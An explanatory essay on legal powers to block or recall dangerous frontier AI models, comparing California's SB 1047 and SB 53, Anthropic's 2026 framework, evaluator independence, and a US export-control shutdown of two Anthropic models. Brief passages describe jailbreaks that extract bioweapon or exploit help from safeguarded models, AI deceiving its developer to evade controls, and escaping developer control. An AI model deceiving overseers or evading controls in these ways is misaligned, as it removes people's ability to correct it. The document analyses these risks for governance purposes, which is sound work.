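# Government power to block unsafe AI models: what developers have asked for and what it would entail

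## What a power to block AI releases is

A power to block AI releases is a government's legal authority to forbid a developer from making a particular AI model available, on the ground that the model is too dangerous. It concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time. During 2026, leading developers, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US government to take on a power of this kind. Congress had not created one by October. That month, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was not yet clear what AI legislation would follow.

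### Five instruments

Blocking is one of five instruments in this debate, and people often argue about one while meaning another. An invented case helps distinguish them. A company called Larch plans to release its new model, Heron, in three weeks. Larch's tests suggest that Heron could coach a biology graduate through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. Larch has trained Heron to refuse such requests and believes this safeguard works. However, an outside tester has found a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, by wording the request in a way that got the forbidden help twice in 500 attempts.

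Under a disclosure duty, Larch must publish what it tested and what it found. It may then release Heron on schedule, even if the results are alarming. The state can act only if the report is missing or false, and the state has to prove that.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If someone uses Heron to make the virus, the victims or the state can sue, and they must typically show that Heron contributed to the attack and that Larch failed to take reasonable care. Larch will answer that the attacker could have learned the same things from textbooks. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make Larch more careful in advance, but no company has enough money to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

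With a blocking power, the release is lawful unless the authority steps in. Within the three weeks, the authority must establish the trigger, which is the finding the law requires before any block. If the government's case is weak or late, Heron is released. The authority also has to know that Heron exists and what the tests showed, so a blocking power is of little use without a disclosure duty. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had shared with members of Congress by November 2026, takes this form. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to a law firm's summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working on a blocking power in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

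Licensing, or pre-approval, reverses the default. Larch has to show that Heron is safe enough and may not release it until the authority approves. If officials do nothing, Heron stays off the market. New aircraft and medicines already need this kind of approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar rule for advanced AI in September 2026. Their bill would require government authorisation to develop certain models and approval before deployment. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

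The choice between blocking and licensing matters here because two successes in 500 attempts prove neither that Heron is dangerous nor that it is safe. With that evidence, Heron would be held back under licensing but released under a blocking power. This kind of uncertainty is normal because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might be able to do, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out.

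Recall applies once Heron is in use. For example, two months after release, a researcher publishes a bypass that works every time, and the authority orders Larch to withdraw or restrict the model. The government still carries the burden of proof, but it now has evidence from real use as well as from laboratory tests. The order also does more damage, because firms and hospitals have by then built Heron into their work. In June 2026 the US government ordered something close to a recall when it told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Legislators have mostly neglected how a recall ends, and none of the forty instruments fully explains when a stopped system may start again.

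### What counts as a release

Larch can use or release Heron in four ways, and a law has to specify which it covers. The company can use the model internally, give selected customers access, open it to the public, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training.

Two California measures treat a company's internal use of a model differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered any use of a model beyond training and reasonable evaluation, including ordinary work inside the company. SB 53, the state's disclosure law of the following year, is narrower. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces its text, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, Larch could use Heron for its own research for a year without deploying it. If Larch were large enough, it would still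 have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use, by default every three months.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit undiscovered software flaws. According to Perez, roughly fifty partner organisations got access. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts that within weeks there were reports of unauthorised users getting in as well.

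So long as Heron runs on machines that Larch controls, Larch can switch it off, however many users it has. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, states in its discussion of the June episode that an administrative order can remove such a model from its users at any time and without notice. The order ends their access, but it cannot take back what they have already learned or built with the model.

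Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, and an order to Larch would not affect those copies. Even sharing weights with a restricted group can have this result. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Thieves could also leak a model's weights before any release. A block on open weights therefore achieves very little unless it comes before publication. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the copies they controlled.

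### Which models and which dangers

Legislators cannot know in advance which models will be dangerous, so they have used size as a first filter. The common measure is training FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached, and California used the same number in both SB 1047 and SB 53. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations a second, the size at which SB 1047's rules for cluster operators began, would need about eleven and a half days of uninterrupted work to reach 10^26. Developers can estimate training FLOP before training starts, but better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

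Most proposals also set a financial threshold to spare small firms. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A "covered developer" is a company that falls under a given rule because of its computing power, revenue or spending.

Four dangers recur: a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out or enable a cyberattack, escape its developer's control, or automate AI research. Automated research is a danger because it could lead to more dangerous models faster than people can check them, even though the research itself injures nobody. When it involves no humans at all, it is called recursive self-improvement.

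SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes committed without human oversight, and loss of control, but not automated research. SB 1047 had touched on automated research by requiring a developer's safety protocol to address the possibility that one model might help create another. The subject had become central by 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

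The developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a finding that the model poses no such risk. Many proposals therefore have an independent evaluator, an outside body with no financial interest in the developer, test its models and review its risk assessments. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and give them 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

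### From a licensing proposal to a disclosure law

The idea predates the events of 2026. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the case for regulating frontier models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that a model can spread quickly once someone copies or steals it. They considered two ways to enforce safety standards. A regulator could penalise breaches after they happen, in serious cases by barring the company from the market. Or the government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one, because a model can be stolen or used internally before deployment.

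They were fairly cautious about the second option, licensing. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that the industry could capture a regulator that lacked enough expertise. Licensing still had prominent supporters at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later and more detailed proposal for approval regulation, records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his company supported licensing.

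California came close to enacting a blocking power the next year. SB 1047 would have applied to models above 10^26 FLOP whose training cost more than $100 million. Before training one, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could be fully shut down. Before using or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

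The central clause of the California Legislature's bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official had to approve a release first, but the state's Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction. A prohibition that a court can enforce before release amounts to a blocking power. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

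Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while it burdened even the most basic uses of large models. He did not object to acting early, and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. Just Security attributes the veto to worries that the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", would discourage open-source development. Critics did raise that concern, but Newsom did not give it as a reason.

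Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that the Attorney General enforces through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislators had narrowed the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not let a regulator halt a release. It too requires published frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier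 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Federal powers in spring 2026

Anthropic therefore held back Mythos Preview voluntarily. That April, Just Security observed that no government could have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone.

In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reviewed the statutes that federal officials already had available. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise critical production and gather information from industry. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order requiring AI model testing, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubted that the act could force a company to hand over a model for vetting, let alone support a standing review system. They thought courts would probably not accept stretching the International Emergency Economic Powers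 Act or the Communications Act that far. That left voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department.

The government had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act that February for the opposite purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to compel the company to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

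Lawyers had anticipated this gap. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that agencies could regulate particular uses of AI, such as in aircraft or medical devices, but that none could restrict access to frontier models as such without an explicit grant of authority from Congress. LawAI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, also said that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. It listed export controls among the more promising substitutes, but according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, foreigners' remote use of American software services had not generally counted as an export until June 2026.

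### Six questions

Perez objects that "kill switch", an engineer's phrase, hides legal choices about who may stop a system, on what evidence and subject to what review. Six questions make those choices explicit. SB 1047 never became law, but it gives an idea of what answers look like.

1. Who is covered? SB 1047 answered with computing power and cost, and Newsom's veto turned largely on that answer.
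2. What is the trigger? An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm sufficed, with no need for the harm to be imminent. A stricter wording protects developers from weak cases and also makes it harder to act on early signs.
3. Who decides? The Attorney General could bring the case, but only a court could order a halt.
4. How quickly? The enforcement clause contained no timetable. A block that arrives after the weights are public is worthless, so this can matter as much as the trigger.
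5. With what remedy? The court could have issued an injunction, imposed penalties and awarded damages. Other schemes allow milder steps, such as restricting a model to certain users.
6. Who reviews the decision? Under SB 1047 the developer would normally have had a hearing before any block, and could have appealed afterwards. Where an agency can act by its own order, the model comes down first and the argument follows.

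## Anthropic's framework of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. In the company's tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help.

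Anthropic measured the jump with an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These are Anthropic's own figures, but there was some outside evidence that the ability was real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison traced one of the reported flaws to 27-year-old code in the OpenBSD operating system, which OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed in March. He wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he still thought the caution was warranted.

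Anthropic instead gave the model to a restricted group. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview only for defensive security work.

Neither the law nor Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks, required it to withhold the model. A footnote in the system card says that the policy did not. A summary in the card, covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic's written rules would apparently have let it release the model, but it held back because of a separate judgement about cyberattacks, which another company could have made differently.

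### The case for going beyond disclosure

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June, Amodei used Mythos Preview as his main evidence that disclosure laws were no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but much less clear how to test for this or prevent it. A detailed law written then could easily have regulated the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own scaling policy, where minor items on a rigid list of requirements could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work while the list left out the biggest risks. Anthropic had therefore backed disclosure laws such as SB 53, which would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

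Amodei now considered the risks concrete enough for those rules. He thought biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps soon after that. He wanted a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Frontier models would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

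On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, which turns the demand made in the essay into a proposal addressed mainly to the US federal government. About half of it covers defences that would help regardless of what AI companies do, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. The other half sets out duties for developers and ways to enforce them.

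The comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter system than the framework contains, because aviation works by licensing. Under the framework, no official has to approve a model before its release, and the government can act only after it finds a violation. In one of the better-known objections, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He predicted long queues of waiting models, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). That is a fair worry about licensing, but under the framework queues would form mainly if there were too few evaluators to carry out the required reviews.

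### Whom and what it covers

The framework covers developers that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. A cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would reach it in about 28 hours, so the financial conditions matter more for a large company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The spending condition covers a laboratory that spends billions before it earns much revenue, which a revenue test like SB 53's would miss.

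However, a small company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model would be exempt. This was Newsom's objection to SB 1047, and Anthropic partly concedes it. It expects that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Unless that agency also changed the financial conditions, the small company would remain exempt.

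The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development where it could accelerate or amplify the other three. The harm has to be catastrophic, which Anthropic describes as "significant death, injury, or damage". Anthropic recommends a definition in line with SB 53's, which sets numerical thresholds for casualties and damage.

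### The reports behind the power

Most of Anthropic's framework concerns the documents that developers and evaluators would write, because the agency would depend on them. A covered developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it evaluates each of the four risks and makes decisions about development and deployment. It would also have to certify its compliance to the agency every year. The developer would write its safety framework itself, and the agency would not prescribe the tests or safeguards in it.

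It must also publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, abilities and limits, when it opens a model to general access. This applies if the model is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four risk areas, or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable earlier model. The rule does not cover models released only to selected partners, as Mythos Preview was, so it would not have required the system card that Anthropic published for that model.

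The model would have had to appear in the developer's next risk report. These reports, issued at least every six months, assess the risk that remains after safeguards. They cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Anthropic says a reader with only the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the company knows. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

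Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer must begin regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator gets the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk. It must protect confidential information but is otherwise largely free to criticise.

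Developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency within 15 days. The term covers the theft of a model's weights or malicious tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The framework has no equivalent of SB 53's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, which is a weakness in a scheme meant to prevent disasters.

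Another weakness is that the framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish examining a model before its release. The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, while the developer publishes a new model's system card when it releases the model. A developer could receive a clean review and launch a much stronger model the next day. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* took Amodei's comparison with aircraft to mean that models should pass inspection before release. That would be the natural way to run such a system, but the drafters of a statute would have to add the requirement.

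### How a block would work

Anthropic labels the duties above as "recommended". For the blocking power it offers only "possible approaches", and it acknowledges that there is much room for debate about how to design one. In its main design, an agency reads the system cards, risk reports and evaluations, and looks for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
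2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

Only the last of these is about danger. The others prevent a developer from avoiding a finding of danger by skipping the evaluation, hiring an evaluator that is not independent, or giving a competent evaluator too little time and inadequate access.

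Once the agency has found a violation, it can seek fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks. It can also seek a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it can seek restrictions on models already in use, which would amount to a recall.

Read literally, this list does not include an order to stop the first release of a dangerous model. The fine comes after deployment, the ban applies to "further" models, and the recall applies to models that customers already have. This is probably loose drafting, since Anthropic's announcement of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Amodei's essay both describe a power to block dangerous deployments. But a court would apply the words of the statute, and the difference would be decisive for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. The framework has no separate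 rule for such models.

Anthropic also lists three safeguards against misuse of the power. The first, court enforcement, requires the agency to sue for a remedy rather than impose one itself. When a catastrophic risk is imminent, the law could allow a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional remedy that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The second, cabined discretion, allows the agency to act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of how dangerous a model is. The third requires the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them, and gives developers expedited court review.

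Legislators may combine these remedies and safeguards as they choose, and Anthropic says they could begin with a lighter-touch version and revisit it as models and evaluators improve. Congress could adopt fines alone, available only through a lawsuit, which would deter dangerous releases but could not stop one. Or it could let the agency withdraw a model by its own order. Both options fit Anthropic's phrase "block or deter", so the headline that the company asked for a blocking power is accurate about the essay but a little too strong for the framework.

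Anthropic opposes preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, unless the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in its framework. A federal law that started with only fines would not meet that condition, so on Anthropic's terms states could continue to pass stricter laws, and companies that want one national rulebook would not get it.

### A disputed finding

An invented example can show how the choice of safeguards matters. Suppose that Congress has enacted the framework and that a company called Larch released its model Heron in March. In its risk report, Larch rates the remaining biological risk as low. It says that a jailbreak worked twice in 500 attempts and that its monitoring closes an account after about 20 suspicious requests. In May, Tarn, an independent evaluator, publishes its review and disagrees with the low rating.

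Larch and Tarn disagree about how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 2-in-500 chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and someone who makes 500 has about an 87 per cent chance. Larch believes that its monitoring will hold nearly everyone to about 20 attempts. Tarn believes that a serious attacker will open more accounts, and it concludes that Heron poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

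Tarn's conclusion is enough to establish a violation, because the framework counts a finding by either the developer or the evaluator. The agency does not have to settle who is right about the accounts. Under cabined discretion, it may not substitute its own view, but it can choose whether to act and which remedy to pursue.

If the agency can impose remedies directly, it might order Larch in June to limit Heron to vetted laboratories and to hold back its next model until Larch has corrected the problem. The order takes effect at once. Larch can seek expedited court review, but its other customers lose Heron in the meantime. If Larch wins in August, they will have gone two months without Heron because of a mistaken finding. Larch might do better to tighten its checks on new accounts and ask Tarn to test Heron again. Tarn would then have more influence over Heron's return than anyone in government.

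With court enforcement, the agency files a lawsuit in June and Heron stays on the market while the parties argue. If Tarn is right, attackers can open accounts during that time. The agency could ask for a provisional restriction if it can show that the risk is imminent, but that would be difficult because Tarn has found a weakness and has no evidence that anyone is using it. The framework also sets no duration for a provisional remedy and no deadline for a fast-tracked case.

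It is also unclear what the judge would decide. If the question is only whether a qualified evaluator made the finding, the hearing would help Larch very little. The judge might instead have to decide whether the finding was correct, and would then hear opposing experts on virology and terrorist behavior. Larch might also argue that Tarn is unqualified, but employing an unqualified evaluator is itself a violation, so winning that argument would replace one ground for action with another. Larch might still accept that result, since it could correct the violation by hiring someone else.

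The choice between the two routes is the most important one the framework leaves open. Direct orders make more sense if the greater worry is a danger that could spread within days, and court enforcement if it is an agency that acts on weak evidence or for political reasons.

### When the developer and the evaluator are both wrong

Now suppose that Tarn had agreed with Larch, but government scientists with access to classified intelligence believe both are mistaken. Under cabined discretion, the agency cannot act on the scientists' belief. Heron stays on sale because the documents are complete, the evaluator is qualified and had enough time, and no one whose opinion counts under this approach has found a significant risk.

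Such shared mistakes are quite likely, because evaluators work partly from the developer's evidence. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers, and therefore posed very little risk of automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR had some independent evidence, including early measurements of the model's abilities. But it also drew on Anthropic's report and system card, so an error in the survey could easily carry over into an outside review.

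Anthropic has also expressed less confidence in some of its own assessments. In the Mythos Preview system card, it judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported greater uncertainty in Anthropic's risk assessment after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

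A harmful incident would not immediately solve the agency's problem. Larch would have to report it within 15 days, but an incident is not one of the four violations. The agency would need a new risk assessment or evaluation that found a significant risk, and the framework mentions no power to order one ahead of schedule. Larch would presumably reassess Heron after a real attack, but a law about mass casualties should probably not rely on it doing so.

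The agency could get around the restriction, for example by claiming that an evaluation which missed the danger must have lacked time, access or expertise. In practice it would then be enforcing its own assessment of the risk, and a judge would have to decide whether its complaint about procedure was sincere.

A government evaluator would be a simpler solution. Anthropic writes that an agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' work itself, which could eventually supplement or replace private evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Policy*, a summary of its positions, the company already submits its models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute for testing before deployment. If a government evaluator's findings counted, however, the government would again be acting on its own view of the risk. Its discretion would stay limited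 only if the office that evaluates models were independent of the one that enforces the law, and the framework does not discuss how to separate them.

Anthropic still had reasons to want the restriction. Amodei's essay calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and The Next Web noted that the company was then fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk. Two days after the framework came out, the government used export-control law to restrict two of the company's newest models, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agency that can act only on a published outside finding is harder to turn against a company out of favour, but it can do nothing when the published findings are wrong. A narrow exception might be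 the better compromise, letting the agency act on its own evidence for a few days while a court or a second evaluator examined it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Tarn's opinion can take Heron off the market, so Larch has a strong interest in who evaluates it. The framework's basic rule has developers "engage" their evaluators, which implies that Larch picks Tarn and, unless Congress arranges something else, pays it. Anthropic requires that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer. But an evaluator that earns a large share of its income from Larch's fees has a financial interest in Larch in any ordinary sense, even if it owns no shares.

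Anthropic calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the evaluator who will require the least of them and judge them most generously. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic suggests funding evaluators through the government or a common fund that the industry pays into.

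Random assignment of evaluators would help a good deal where it applied. If one evaluator in five is lenient, a developer who can choose freely can hire that one every time, but under random assignment would get it only one time in five. Evaluators would also have less reason to be lenient, since leniency would no longer bring them work.

Several problems would remain. Anthropic only says that agencies "could" do this, and someone would have to decide which cases are high-stakes before the evaluation meant to show that. A lottery also needs enough competent evaluators to choose from, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature ecosystem of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected that the assessor institutions needed for OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, mostly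 did not exist yet. If only two or three organisations were qualified, each would expect to evaluate the same developer again and might hesitate to offend it. Some of their staff might also hope to work for the developer, which is why Anthropic mentions cooling-off periods.

The ratings give the government some of the influence that the limits on its discretion were meant to deny it. An agency that wanted more models blocked could give its best ratings to the strictest evaluators, and one that wanted fewer blocked could favor the most lenient. A published rating method and a right of appeal would limit this. An agency can also grade the rigor of an evaluator's reasoning more easily than the correctness of its conclusions, because the catastrophes in question are rare and a wrong conclusion may go unnoticed for years.

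I think pooled funding is the more important half of the proposal, but Anthropic leaves it optional. Even if Larch does not choose its evaluator, the evaluator is only partly independent while Larch pays it. Random assignment and pooled funding together would resolve most of the worry about developers shopping for lenient evaluators, but they would not prevent mistakes that all the evaluators share.

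### What changed after 2024

Two years earlier, Anthropic had objected to a similar power. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of a California Assembly committee, it declined to support SB 1047 as it then stood (Anthropic, 2024). One of its main objections was to "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for this, because officials could easily be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes and developers needed room to experiment.

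Anthropic wanted the California bill to rely on deterrence. Companies would design and publish their own safety plans, and a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan contributed to it. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have reviewed annual certification reports from developers. Under the 2026 framework, developers certify their compliance to a government agency every year.

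In its 2024 letter, Anthropic accepted enforcement before harm in three situations: when a company failed to publish or implement a safety plan, when it made materially false statements about the plan, and when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The new framework goes further mainly because it requires only a "significant" risk, which need not be imminent. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, and it proposed the same 15-day deadline in 2026.

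California's legislators adopted many of the company's amendments, and on 21 August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". In this second letter, he still called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, when best practices were better established, as they were in the aerospace and car industries. Anthropic published its framework a little under two years later and modelled it on aircraft regulation.

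So the company had said that its position might change, and roughly when, but the reason it gave in 2026 was not the one it had anticipated. Amodei had tied stricter rules to better knowledge of what works in 2024, whereas in 2026 he argued for them on the grounds that the danger had arrived, citing Mythos Preview as proof. The framework still describes frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline, so Anthropic apparently decided that it could no longer wait for the science to mature.

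This change of mind is defensible, but it does not remove the original objection. In 2024 Anthropic feared that state officials would enforce mistaken ideas about safety. The framework reduces that risk by assigning the technical judgement to evaluators instead of officials, though Anthropic itself says that most of these evaluators do not exist yet.

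## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, the day before it published its framework. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

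Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would still get little of use to an attacker. Anthropic had also warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards.

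Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and both accounts may be true.

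### The shutdown

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reposted. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it, the Miami Herald reported.

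People familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and Gizmodo reported a slightly shorter deadline. In its own statements, Anthropic said the order took effect immediately but mentioned no deadline. By midnight the company had switched off both models for all users, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. The export regulations do not count citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, but to keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to check every user's immigration status, and it said it could not reliably verify even nationality in real time. Reddie remarks in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since officials would come under more pressure if American customers lost the models too. He offers no evidence of that motive, and a cautious lawyer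 would probably have advised a complete shutdown anyway, given the criminal penalties and the 90-minute deadline.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from American allies and from people who were using it to repair software. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

### How the models came back

Published accounts disagree about how long the suspension lasted and how completely it ended. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives its length as two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives roughly three. S&P Global (2026) wrote that the government had only "partially reversed" the restriction. Much of the disagreement arises because the two models were restored through different steps.

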